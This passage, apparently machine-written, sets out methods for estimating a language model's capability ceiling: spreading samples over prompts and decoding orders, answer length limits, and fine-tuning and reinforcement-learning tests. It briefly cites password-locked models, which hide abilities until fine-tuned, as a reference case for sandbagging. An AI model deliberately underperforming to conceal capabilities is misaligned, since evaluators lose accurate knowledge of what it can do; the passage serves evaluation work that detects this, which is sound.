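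An evaluator who wants to estimate the ceiling should start by spreading the attempts over several set-ups. For example, 1,024 attempts could cover four prompts in both free and left-to-right order, with 128 attempts for each combination. If the model succeeds 5% of the time in one of the eight combinations and never in the others, this plan has a 99.9% chance of producing at least one success. Running all 1,024 attempts in one of the other combinations would produce none. The drawback of spreading attempts is that zero successes in a combination gives a looser upper bound on its success rate, 2.3% instead of 0.29%.

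The prompts should differ in more than wording. They could include a worked example, an instruction to plan first, or part of the solution for the model to finish. A partial solution gives away some of the answer, so the evaluator should report the results from these prompts separately.

More steps can help by letting the model fill one token per forward pass, which avoids errors from choosing several at once, or by allowing a longer answer with room for more working. Length matters particularly for masked diffusion models, which can't extend an answer beyond its preset number of positions. If the shortest solution a model can produce takes 300 tokens, it won't appear in a 256-token answer, however many are sampled. For tasks that involve tools, the evaluator should also vary the number of turns.

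The last addition is a fine-tuning test. The evaluator trains copies of the model on, say, 4, 64 and 512 correct solutions and tests them on different problems, again in both orders. A large improvement after four examples suggests that the model already had the ability, as in the password-locked models, while a slow improvement looks more like new learning. Training a weaker model on the same examples helps to distinguish these cases. If it improves just as fast, that suggests the examples mainly teach the answer format.

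If good solutions to train on are scarce but a program can check answers, the model can be trained with reinforcement learning instead. The training data should then include easier versions of the task and a few worked examples that combine its parts, since Qu's models often needed these before they could earn any reward.

A fine-tuning test can also fail to bring out an ability because of its training examples. Supervised fine-tuning made Zhai and colleagues' model worse on dependent questions, but GRPO on the same questions did not. The evaluator should therefore report the best result from any set-up as a lower bound on what training could reach, and list the set-ups that failed.
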